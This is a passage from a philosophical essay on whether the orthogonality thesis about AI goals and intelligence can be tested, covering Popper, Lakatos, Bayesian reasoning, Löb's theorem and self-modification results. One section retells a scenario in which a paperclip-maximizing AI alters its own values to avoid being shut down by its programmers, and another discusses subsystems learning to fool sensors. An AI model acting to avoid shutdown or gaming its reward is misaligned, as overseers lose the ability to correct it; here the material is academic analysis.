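Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, thinks we should ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is testable. Dowsers say that they can find underground water by walking over it with a stick. Field tests have repeatedly refuted this, so dowsing is falsifiable, but that is no reason to take it seriously. Atomic theory was worth pursuing even though it was impossible to test for a long time. Norton accepts that unfalsifiability can be a sign that people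 are evading the evidence. For example, the physicist William Barrett suggested in 1911 that dowsing works because dowsers are clairvoyant.

Norton's criticism is fair, but Popper's rule is still useful for deciding which rescues are worth investigating. Whether to believe a rescue depends on what the investigation finds. Until somebody has studied paid agents, the claim that *U* is intractable is an untested hypothesis, as Vulcan was when Le Verrier proposed it.

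### Lakatos and the protected core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from conflicting results. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core", such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core.

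Lakatos judged a whole series of changes instead of a single theory. The series is progressive if each change adds new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only fit the theory to facts already known, or if the new predictions keep failing.

Lakatos imagined a physicist who finds a planet straying from its calculated path. The physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it, but astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no dust, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. The physicist never has to blame Newton's theory. Popper's rule would allow each proposal because it is testable, but the series is degenerating because nothing he predicts is found.

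For the orthogonality thesis, the core would be the strong form, and the belt would include the four assumptions about the laboratory. Suppose *U* is to keep a thousand balloons hovering above a city square, and the agents that want *U* often lose balloons. A defender says that the wind between tall buildings is too hard to predict. She predicts that paid agents will lose just as many balloons, and that the agents that want *U* will do well inside a large hall. If both predictions come true, her rescue is progressive, like the discovery of Neptune. If paid agents have no trouble with the wind, she was wrong about why the others failed.

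Lakatos also thought that many theories contain an exclusive hedge, so a surprising result shows only that the theory and the assumption that nothing interfered can't both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as one example the generalization that overloaded threads break, which fails if a magnet is holding up some of the weight.

Lakatos described testing the assumption that nothing interfered by naming things that might have interfered and looking for them one at a time. If people check for magnets, hidden supports and faulty scales and find none, the assumption is well supported, and it becomes more reasonable to blame the generalization. Researchers could treat the laboratory's failures the same way, by checking the builders, the method and what the agents really wanted. They can never check everything, but the longer they search without finding interference, the harder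 it is to defend the generalization by blaming interference.

A weakness of Lakatos's account is that it sets no deadline, so a programme's defenders can always ask for more time. He thought a young programme might need decades to become progressive, and that it wasn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating one.

Lakatos also held that nothing refutes a theory until a better one is available. By that standard, critics of the strong form would have to explain which goals add difficulty and why. That seems too demanding, because if well-run comparisons found that committed agents needed 80% more computing power than paid agents for many different goals, this would count heavily against the strong form even if nobody could explain it. An explanation would still help, especially if it predicted which other goals would show a similar gap.

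### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Lakatos and Popper advise on how to respond to a failed prediction, but they don't say how much it should lower confidence in a theory. Bayesian philosophers try to work this out. They treat degrees of belief as probabilities and use Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely.

The best-known Bayesian analysis of Duhem's problem is Jon Dorling's, which uses an example from the study of the moon's motion. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for a gradual speeding-up of the moon, and astronomers saw this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected figure didn't match the observations. Hardly anyone doubted Newton's theory as a result. Astronomers instead gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

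Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that it was rational to blame the auxiliary hypothesis rather than Newton's theory for the mismatch. Before the mismatch, he gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. Afterwards, the theory falls to about 0.897 and the auxiliary hypothesis to about 0.003.

This difference depends mainly on how well rival theories explain the observation, and less on the initial probabilities. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis at 0.9, they end at about 0.56 and 0.07, so the auxiliary hypothesis still takes nearly all the blame even though people had trusted it more. Dorling guessed that only about 2% of the probability belonging to Newton's rivals went to theories that would make the moon speed up in roughly the right way, so abandoning Newton would hardly have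 helped. He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories led people to expect the rise that actually happened, so the failure seriously damaged Marx's theory.

The same method can be applied to the laboratory, using invented numbers. Let *T* be the strong form, *A* the claim that *U* is tractable, and *E* the repeated failure to build a capable agent that wants *U*. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.8 for *T* and 0.6 for *A*, and thinks that neither depends on the other. She expects failure with a probability of only 0.05 if both are true, 0.6 if *U* is tractable but the strong form is false, and 0.9 if *U* is intractable. There are four possibilities:

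| Strong form (*T*) | *U* is tractable (*A*) | Probability beforehand | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| True | False | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| False | True | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| False | False | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.456, which is how likely she thought failure was overall. To find her new probability for *T*, she divides the products from the rows in which *T* is true by this total:

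P(*T* | *E*) = (0.024 + 0.288) / 0.456 ≈ 0.68.

The result for *A* is (0.024 + 0.072) / 0.456 ≈ 0.21. The failures have made her slightly less confident in the strong form and convinced her that *U* is probably intractable. She is reasoning correctly if she defends the thesis by blaming intractability.

Now suppose that paid agents had already achieved *U* many times before the laboratory started, so she gave *A* a probability of 0.98. With everything else unchanged, *T* falls from 0.8 to about 0.31, while *A* falls only to about 0.90. The same failures now count heavily against the strong form, because she can no longer plausibly blame them on the goal.

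She can also test paid agents after the failures. If she establishes that *U* is tractable, her probability for *T* drops from 0.68 to 0.25. If she establishes that *U* is intractable, it goes back up to 0.8, because she assigned failure the same probability for an intractable goal whether or not the strong form is true.

As in the case of the moon, a lot depends on the alternatives. If she had put the chance of failure at a tractable goal at 0.05 whether or not the strong form was true, *T* would have stayed at 0.8. Doubts about the builders and their method also matter. Suppose these doubts raise the chance of failure at a tractable goal to 0.4 if the strong form is true and 0.75 if it is false. Even with *A* at 0.98, *T* falls only to about 0.69. So even when a goal is shown to be tractable, failure is weak evidence against the strong form if the laboratory was likely to fail anyway.

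Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in 2001, which Gershman uses. It assumes that the evidence does nothing except rule out the combination of the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis. If *t* is the initial probability of the theory and *a* is the probability of the auxiliary hypothesis given the theory, the theory's new probability is

*t* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *at*).

With *t* at 0.8, this gives 0.62 if *a* is 0.6 and 0.07 if *a* is 0.98. These results count more heavily against the strong form than those of the longer calculation, because the formula treats failure as impossible when the strong form is true and the goal is tractable. Real laboratories can fail through bad luck, so the longer calculation suits this case better. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper comparing the two approaches, also favors Dorling's as a general solution to the problem.

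All these calculations assume that the strong form could be false. If it were true by definition, its probability would have to be 1 from the start, and no evidence could lower it. Someone who gives it 0.8 because she is unsure of the facts can't also defend it as true by definition.

### Where the numbers come from

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two prominent Bayesians, thought that Dorling's examples showed how to solve Duhem's problem, and that no other approach could begin to. Mayo (1997) disagrees in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. She calls the exercise a "homework problem", in which a philosopher looks for probabilities that justify what scientists did. Someone else can swap the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis and conclude that the theory was to blame.

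The laboratory example has the same problem. A critic might start with 0.6 for the strong form and 0.8 for tractability, and agree with the defender about everything else. The failures then reduce his confidence in the strong form to 0.33, but his confidence in tractability only to about 0.55. Although both have done the arithmetic correctly, the critic blames the thesis and the defender blames the goal.

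Mayo also doubts that people can estimate the other numbers. The chance of failure if the strong form is false (0.6 for a tractable goal) is supposed to cover every alternative to the strong form, including those nobody has thought of. People who already know about the failures also have to guess how likely those failures would have seemed beforehand.

In her view, scientists settle such questions with evidence rather than by describing their beliefs. They refuse to blame an auxiliary hypothesis until there is positive evidence that it is false, and they look for that evidence without relying on their opinion of the main theory. She wants the evidence to come from a severe test, which is roughly one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A single half-hearted attempt to achieve *U* for pay would be a poor test of intractability, because it would probably fail even if *U* were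 easy. If dozens of well-equipped paid agents failed, that would be much better evidence.

*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar approach on Popper's behalf. The paper argues that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to testing, just as they can for theories, and use the results to decide what to do. It claims that Popper's method handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian one does.

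Mayo is right that the calculation can't show anyone where to start, but it does support her advice to test auxiliary hypotheses separately. Suppose two people agree about everything except how likely *U* is to be tractable, which one puts at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. After the failures they will disagree about the strong form. If they then establish that *U* is tractable, both will give the strong form a probability of 0.25, because their earlier opinions about *U* no longer matter. A separate test removes the disagreement about *U* that lets a defender of the strong form blame the goal whenever she likes, though it won't remove a disagreement about the strong form itself.

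It is legitimate to blame failed predictions on the goal being intractable if people had reason, before the failures, to doubt that it was tractable, and if someone can check this without relying on agents that want the goal. Without such a check, this explanation may be reasonable but is still a guess.

Defenders may also find hidden obstacles more convincing than they should. Gershman describes an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that the cause was unreliable. He argues that such reasoning is often rational, because a few strong causes do explain what happens in many situations, but that it can also lead people to preposterous beliefs.

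### When a series of rescues degenerates

Blaming one failure on an intractable goal may be reasonable, but repeated failures count more and more against the strong form. Suppose the laboratory fails with five different goals, each of which independently had a 0.6 probability of being tractable. If the strong form is true, the chance of failing with any one goal is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. If it is false, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the strong form by 0.39/0.72, or about 0.54.

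| Goals that have failed | Probability of the strong form |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.16 |

After five failures, each goal still has a probability of about 0.57 of being intractable, so a defender of the strong form can correctly say of any one goal that it was probably intractable. But she would be wrong to keep giving the strong form a probability of 0.8, as though these explanations cancelled the failures. It is much less likely that all five goals were intractable than that any particular one was.

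These numbers assume that nobody investigates. If paid agents turned out to fail at all five goals, the strong form would return to 0.8 and the defender would deserve credit for having said so. The series would be degenerating, in Lakatos's sense, if some of the following happened instead:

- The only evidence that each goal was intractable was the failure that the defender wanted to explain.
- Paid agents achieved the goals, and she responded by blaming the builders or their method, again without separate evidence.
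- She changed her standard of tractability from one goal to the next, for example by counting a complicated concept as an obstacle only when an agent had failed.
- Her excuses led to no correct predictions about other goals, while a critic's theory about extra costs did.

None of these would strictly refute the strong form. A defender might blame the wind for the lost balloons, then the builders when paid agents cope with the wind, and then the training method when the same builders succeed with other goals. She could still be right about the method, but she has been wrong twice, and others have good reason to ask her to name the goals she considers intractable before the laboratory tries the next one.

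## What a mathematical result could refute

Suppose that before a laboratory starts work, a defender of the strong form lists every goal she considers intractable. Making marbles isn't on the list, and she never changes it. The laboratory builds a thousand agents that want marbles for their own sake, and all of them waste resources. She can still correctly reply that nobody has tried the other possible designs. She doesn't need the tractability condition for this reply, because the strong form is only the claim that a suitable agent exists.

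### "For every" and "there is"

"There is an agent that wants marbles and makes them efficiently" is an existence claim, like "Unicorns exist", so no observation can contradict it. But an existence claim about a specific place, such as "There is a spider in this box", is easy to refute, because anyone can search the box.

The strong form makes an existence claim about every tractable goal. The philosopher John Watkins called such claims "all-and-some" statements, and one of his examples was that every event has a cause. Finding the causes of a million events doesn't prove this, because the next event may have none, and failing to find an event's cause doesn't refute it, because the cause may be hidden.

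The inequality that compares the costs of committed and paid agents has the same shape. It is equivalent to saying that for every paid agent *p* within the budget, there is a committed agent *a* with the same goal and the same score such that

cost(*a*) ≤ cost(*p*) + *ε*.

The strong form is hard to falsify for two reasons. The first is its open-ended tractability condition, which its defenders can repair by measuring difficulty with paid agents. The second is that, even after this repair, the strong form is still a claim that there is a committed agent that can match the paid one. Researchers could find a paid agent that no known committed agent can match, but they couldn't observe that no matching committed agent is possible.

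The budget makes the second problem less severe in principle. If an agent's program has to fit into a million bits, there are fewer than 2^1,000,001 possible programs. If each also has to finish within a fixed number of steps, someone could in theory run them all and see what they do. The claim is then like the one about the spider in the box, except that this box is too large for anyone to search. No search is needed for a proof, which can cover every program at once.

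### How a proof covers every design

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Geometers had looked for such a method since ancient Greece, but two thousand years of failure had not shown that none existed.

Proofs can also show that a task requires a minimum number of steps. Suppose you want to sort five playing cards by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can give at most 2^6 = 64 different sequences of results. But five cards can start in 120 orders, so at least two of those orders must give the same results, and the method will sort one of them wrongly. Every method, including those nobody has invented yet, therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. A theorem against the strong form would have to prove a similar kind of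 minimum for agents.

A claim that only a proof could refute can still have content. Geometers who thought they could trisect any angle with compass and straightedge were wrong, and explaining what "angle" means wouldn't have corrected them. Someone can also reasonably give an unproved conjecture a probability of 0.8, even though the conjecture couldn't have been false if it is true. Nobody who understands an empty claim such as *A*(*U*) = *A*(*U*) is unsure of it in this way.

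A proof applies only to things that fit its definitions. Archimedes knew how to trisect an angle with a ruler that has two marks on it, and Wantzel's theorem doesn't contradict him because it assumes an unmarked ruler. Similarly, a theorem about agents would need exact definitions of "agent" and "wants *U*". A defender of the strong form could reply that some possible minds don't fit those definitions. Critics would then have to show that the definitions suit the minds people care about, which is partly an empirical question.

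### The theorem that would refute the strong form

The theorem would describe a family of goals *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on, each with a score to reach, and prove two things about them:

- For each goal, some paid agent can reach the score at a realistic cost.
- Every possible committed agent needs more than that cost plus the allowance.

Suppose a paid agent can achieve the *n*th goal with *n*² units, while every committed agent needs at least 2^*n*. When *n* is 10, the figures are 100 and 1,024. When *n* is 20, they are 400 and more than a million. This gap soon exceeds any allowance anybody would defend. A single goal with a gap slightly above the allowance would also refute the inequality, but people would argue about whether the allowance was too strict.

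The goals would have to be about outward results, since the thesis exempts goals about the agent's own thinking. The gap would also have to appear at realistic sizes, and the lower bound would need an unconditional proof. Many results about hard problems depend on unproved assumptions, which can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did when OpenAI refuted it.

Armstrong's idea of putting a paid agent and its paymaster into one AI limits where critics could find such goals. If the combined AI counts as wanting *U*, the theorem can't hold for goals that take few resources to monitor, such as making paperclips. Critics would have to look for goals that take many resources to monitor, or prove that the combined AI doesn't want *U*.

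A proof could also settle the question in favour of the strong form by giving a general method for turning any paid agent into a committed one with little extra difficulty. Armstrong's construction does this for goals that are easy to monitor, if one accepts that the result is a committed agent, but nobody has a method that works for every goal.

### Agents that can't vouch for their successors

The best-known mathematical difficulty in this area comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can prove things about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove the statement "if this system proves *S*, then *S* is true". Then it can also prove *S*.

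Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for an AI that builds successors with the same goals. They call such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. If an AI acts only after proving that an action is good for its goal, it may try to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general proof that any action the successor proves good really is good. But if it could prove this for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones. An AI with consistent axioms therefore can't prove this, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

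The obstacle seems to make it harder for an AI to stay loyal to its goal, and the proof applies whatever that goal is. An AI that wanted money or the welfare of all sapient life would face the same obstacle. So the theorem doesn't show that any family of goals is harder to have than others.

Löb's theorem could still put committed agents at a disadvantage to some paid ones. A paid agent that doesn't care what its successors want can build them without any guarantee about their goals, and they will keep making paperclips as long as somebody pays them. A committed agent would be at a disadvantage if it always needed a guarantee that took a lot of resources to get. But the theorem doesn't force it to get one. A committed agent can take a risk on a successor it can't fully vouch for, as parents and company founders do.

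Later work has also found ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents, each of which can justify activating the next. The agents' power to prove things never falls below a level set at the start. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reflect on their own reasoning, and presents two logics that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than complete verification.

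Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to prove that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximize expected utility have no reason to rewrite themselves. Their proofs apply to any utility function that meets those assumptions.

### Limits on self-improvement

Suppose an automatic "gate" decides whether an AI should accept a proposed change to itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

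The proof constructs a program that makes the gate's decision wrong. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement computes the gate's decision about the replacement itself. If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. No gate can therefore always be right, and a randomized gate that is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

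This theorem covers every possible gate, and a refutation of the strong form would need that kind of generality. But it is just as general about goals. It applies to any way of scoring programs that depends only on their behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. It does not apply to a goal that ranks everything equally, because a gate that rejects every change is then always right. An agent that wants paperclips therefore faces the same limit as one that wants money.

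A committed agent could also protect its goal by rejecting every doubtful change, though it would miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues show that full guarantees are possible again if the gate tests a limited number of proposals for a limited time, but these guarantees cover only the score on those tests. They construct a series of changes that each raise this score while making the program worse by the true standard. Such changes would be a serious danger to an agent that wants to keep its goal, but the paper doesn't show that the danger is greater for some goals than for others.

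Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a self-modifying learner keeps a guarantee of doing well on new examples, whatever its data are like, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the range of hypotheses it can ever reach. For example, a program that fits curves to data might allow itself more complicated curves whenever they improve the fit. With no upper limit on complexity, it may end up fitting chance patterns in its data and lose that guarantee.

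In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent changes itself whenever the change brings an immediate gain by its own standards, so the wrong standards can ruin its ability to learn. But an agent that cares about paperclips far in the future has a reason to avoid this, because it will make fewer of them if it stops learning. Wang and colleagues also give a simple safeguard, in which the agent accepts a change only if the change clearly improves its performance on fresh data and keeps its complexity under a cap. The safeguard doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal.

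The results about keeping a goal depend more on how good the agent's decisions are. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose actions can change its future policy or its future utility function. A perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences, and judges them by its present goal, loses nothing by having this ability. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that an agent that makes slightly worse choices can lose a great deal. In the worst case, its loss by step *t* is

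min(*ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − *γ*)).

Here *ε* is the size of the mistakes the agent may make (not the allowance in the strong form), and *γ* is how much it values each step compared with the one before.

For example, suppose an agent can gain up to 1 unit per step and values each step at 90% of the previous one, so its total is at most 10 units. Suppose it may also make choices that are up to 0.01 units worse than the best. If it changed itself in a way that ruined everything from step 67 onwards, it would lose 10 units as valued at step 67. Valued at the first step, the loss is only 10 × 0.9^66, slightly less than 0.01 units, so the agent might accept the change.

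Mistakes in the agent's beliefs about the world, or about what it should value, don't build up like this. The danger is greater for impatient agents, so the result does distinguish between goals to some extent. But an impatient agent looking ahead from the first step loses almost nothing it cares about. The formula also describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that actual agents need not do so badly. A refutation would have to show that even the best committed agent does badly.

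### When others can see what an agent wants

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe what they consider counterexamples to strong orthogonality. Their strong thesis is that in *any* environment, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such combination, *some* environments allow it. Yudkowsky's distinction between strong and weak is about difficulty, so a counterexample to their strong thesis is not necessarily a counterexample to his.

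In the main story, an AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers can turn it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they wouldn't believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about them as well as paperclips, and lets them see that it has. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

Such changes make sense only if the AI cares how others treat it and others can at least partly see what it wants. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change, and Miller and colleagues accept that the thesis holds for such an AI. At the other extreme, many equally advanced AIs compete for barely enough resources to survive. Those that care more about being good allies get more help, so each keeps giving up a little more of its original goal until the survivors all want nearly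 the same thing.

This argument is informal, but even a formal version would not refute Yudkowsky's strong form. The AI in the story wanted paperclips from the start and chose an effective way of getting them. An AI that made paperclips only for the money would have had the same trouble, since its programmers would hardly have trusted it more.

An agent that loves paperclips would do worse than one that makes them for pay if others treated it worse. For example, a king might destroy every machine that loves paperclips. Demski and colleagues would call his kingdom "unfair", because it punishes agents for how they think rather than for what they do. They assume fairness in their theorems, since a sufficiently hostile environment could punish any kind of mind. The strong form needs the same assumption, and Yudkowsky's reference to the agent's "necessary internal cognition" suggests that he intends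 it.

Fairness is a definite condition, met when two agents that act the same way get the same results. But it excludes situations that may matter a great deal. If people can inspect an AI's goals, they probably will, and they will treat the AI according to what they find. Miller and colleagues may be right about which goals would survive in such a world, even if wanting paperclips takes no extra thought.

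### Goals that might not survive reflection

Christiano suggested that perhaps only some tractable goals can be stable when a powerful AI with limited computing power reflects on itself. This comes closer than any of the theorems above to the form a refutation would need. He didn't think it was the most likely possibility, but he thought it deserved significant probability. Arbital reports his view second-hand, with a caveat that it may not quote him correctly.

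His reason was that an AI may need to keep retraining its own parts, and so needs a way to tell whether they are doing well. If its goal is a high reading on a sensor, it can check the sensor, but if its goal is for the world to contain many diamonds, a part could learn to fool the sensors instead of making diamonds. The AI might be unable to tell the difference, and over time it might stop pursuing diamonds.

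A proof that this must happen would cover a suitable family of goals, those about the world beyond an agent's senses. Human welfare might be one of them, which is why Arbital calls the possibility bad news for people who want to build a friendly AI.

The proof would also have to show that paid agents don't have the same problem, which is less clear. If aliens inspect each diamond and pay at once, they do the difficult checking for a paid agent, which can learn from the payments which of its parts are making real diamonds. For a fair comparison, the aliens should pay only at the end, so that a paid agent has to train its parts without their help, just as a committed agent does. It might still have an advantage because its own terminal goal is easier to check, but nobody has proved that this advantage exists or that a clever committed agent couldn't overcome it.

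### Taylor's arguments

Taylor gives several arguments against strong orthogonality, but says that neither these nor the opposing arguments are mathematically rigorous. Each argument might still help researchers decide where to look for a theorem.

Taylor begins with the limits of computation. An ideally rational agent has consistent probabilities and a utility function, but calculating with these exactly is intractable in a complicated world. Weak minds fall far short of this ideal, and stronger minds come closer to it, partly because others can take money from an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. She concludes that intelligence and values are not independent.

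The argument is right about how consistent an agent's values are, but it implies much less about what those values are, since an agent that wants staples can be as consistent as one that wants paperclips. A commenter on her essay called consistency a weak constraint and noted that there may be others. So the argument doesn't prove the thesis, but it also doesn't provide critics with a family of goals that are especially hard to build an agent to pursue.

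Her next argument is that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 4 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. Bob thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, and for him the umbrella is worth 2 in the rain and −2 otherwise. The expected values are

Ann: 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−2) = 1

Bob: 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−2) = 2/3.

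If leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 to both, both will take it. Taylor shows that two agents will always make the same choices if one thinks certain situations are twice as likely, relative to the rest, as the other does, but cares half as much about what happens in them. She argues that intelligence affects beliefs, so if values and beliefs are interchangeable, it probably affects values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because some beliefs might be as independent of intelligence as values are supposed to be.

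The same fact can support the strong form. Taylor suggests imagining that the aliens will pay for paperclips in the far future, perhaps in another universe. An agent that firmly believed this would make paperclips even if no payment ever came, so it would behave like an agent that wanted them for their own sake. The belief implies nothing about what the agent could observe, so it needn't make the agent worse at science. If holding such a belief adds little difficulty, then having the goal apparently adds little difficulty too.

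Taylor doubts that a reflective agent would leave such a belief alone. Her model is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs and the prices serve as probabilities. The eventual prices of undecidable statements depend on how the market was set up, but they still shift in predictable ways as the prices become more consistent with one another. If some statements described how good various outcomes are, Taylor expects their prices would shift too, so the agent's values would change as it thought.

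This shows that one design wouldn't keep its values completely fixed, but not that every design must change them or that preventing the change would take a lot of resources. Taylor adds that researchers had tried and failed to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary Bayesian updating, a reinterpretation that would have made a fixed set of values more plausible. Demski and colleagues have since described unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat that gives such an interpretation. They call their ideas about using it preliminary, but the earlier failures are now weaker evidence for Taylor's view.

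Taylor also argues that intelligent agents change their ontology, meaning their picture of what kinds of things exist. People valued food, friends and freedom long before they knew any physics, and it isn't obvious how to describe these things in terms of quantum fields. Ideally, there would be an exact translation from the new picture into the old one, but major changes in physics haven't allowed that. Any inexact translation distorts the old values, and Taylor thinks choosing the least bad distortion is itself a matter of preference.

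One commenter replied that there might be a general method for moving from any ontology to another, and that a few unsatisfying attempts to find one are very weak evidence against it. Taylor answered that she would change her mind if somebody found one. Even if nobody does, critics would need to show that the problem is worse for committed agents. An agent that works for pay also has to decide what counts as a paperclip once its theory of physics has changed. If it can work out what the aliens would accept as a paperclip, a committed agent could adopt the same standard, unless it had some reason to reject it.

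Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean complete independence, though she isn't sure what the number measures. One reader guessed 60. Proving a theorem about the angle would at least require defining what it measures.

### Ideal agents with any goal

AIXI gives the thesis less mathematical support than Armstrong first claimed. He wrote that the thesis "seems trivially true" for ideal agents such as AIXI, because one can plug in any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI maximizes a reward it receives through its senses, and that its hypotheses can describe the world in completely different terms, so there is no fixed place to insert a goal about, say, diamonds. Armstrong accepted the correction.

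Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since filled part of this gap in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over an agent's whole history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if what happens very late makes very little difference to its value.

Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/*n* if it presses a button at step *n*, and 0 if it never presses it. Whichever step it chooses, it would score higher by waiting one more, so no policy is best. A paid agent with the same task would have no best policy either, so the difficulty comes from the goal.

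The result covers a huge range of goals, but it doesn't directly cover goals about things in the world, such as diamonds, because a history contains only what the agent did and what it observed. An agent that maximizes a function of its observations might be satisfied with a convincing picture of diamonds. Goals about things in the world are also the ones Christiano thought might be harder to keep.

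AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on and never has to consider rewriting itself. Arbital concedes that simple formulas of this kind leave open whether reflection could push every agent towards one particular goal. Research on tiling agents is meant to address this question. In the simplest theorem of Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses a single policy for all situations at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, a policy under which the agent rewrites itself can do no better than one that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The agent therefore has no reason to change its goal, whatever that goal is.

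No real agent could plan everything in advance. Another of their theorems lets the agent choose one action at a time, but needs stronger assumptions. Each act of self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must know how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

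### From ideal agents to efficient ones

Arbital uses these ideal agents to put the burden of proof on critics. In early 2017, the most advanced agents of this kind could reflect on themselves and keep a freely chosen utility function, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential. A problem of size *n* would take something like 2^(2^*n*) steps, which is about four billion when *n* is 5 and a 309-digit number when *n* is 10. Researchers hope to find faster versions. Someone who thinks that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must therefore claim that efficient versions exist for agents with that goal but not for agents that want paperclips. According to Arbital, there is no reason to expect this difference.

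That is a good argument against people who think all intelligent agents will converge on kindness, but it is weaker against someone who thinks a few kinds of goals are harder to pursue efficiently than others. Christiano offered a possible explanation for such a difference, but no proof.

A slow method that tries everything often works equally well for very different problems, while fast methods depend on the details. A program that lists every route through a city can find the shortest or the longest route that visits no junction twice. Fast methods exist for the shortest route, but nobody knows one for the longest. So two goals can be equally easy to give to an unlimited agent, while one is much harder than the other for a limited agent. This example doesn't count against the strong form, because someone paid to plan routes would find the longest just as hard. But defenders still need a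 reason to think that none of the difference in difficulty comes from wanting the goal.

Armstrong tries to support the strong form with a variant of his thought experiment about designers who have a million years. In the variant, a super-agent with almost unlimited resources designs the most effective agent that could exist in our world for any given goal. But even a perfect design might need twice the resources of an agent that pursues the same goal for pay, in which case the strong form would be false.

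Ideal models leave out that a real agent is part of the world it is trying to change, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe in *Embedded Agency*. The agent's model of the world therefore has to be smaller than the world, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical object. Tětek and colleagues show that this kind of difference between ideal and real agents can matter, since even small errors in an agent's choices can remove a guarantee that perfect agents have.

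Ideal agents are also no use for testing the cost inequality, because an agent that needs unlimited computing power exceeds every realistic budget, whether it is paid to pursue a goal or values the goal for its own sake. Demski and colleagues list conditions that they hope will lead to a theorem about agents with limited computing power, but it is still a conjecture. A proof would show that such an agent can be content to keep its goal, but someone would still have to work out how much computing power it needs compared with an agent that does the same work for pay.

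## What AI systems already built could show

AI developers could start making that comparison with existing systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will work towards almost any harmless goal a user describes. Developers can also train a model to pursue a goal without instructions. The same model can therefore serve as a paid agent and, if the training works, as a committed one.

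### One model, many goals

Researchers would list many goals that a computer can score in a simulated world, such as making paperclips or keeping a forest healthy. They would draw 60 at random, so that nobody could pick goals that suited one side of the argument. For each goal, they would make two copies of one base model, instruct the first to pursue the goal, and train the second until it pursued the goal unprompted. They would then give both copies the same amount of computing power and compare their scores.

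Let *k* be the model's general skill, *h*(*U*) the points that any agent loses because the goal *U* is hard, and *c*(*U*) the points that the trained copy loses because it wants *U* for its own sake. Then, roughly,

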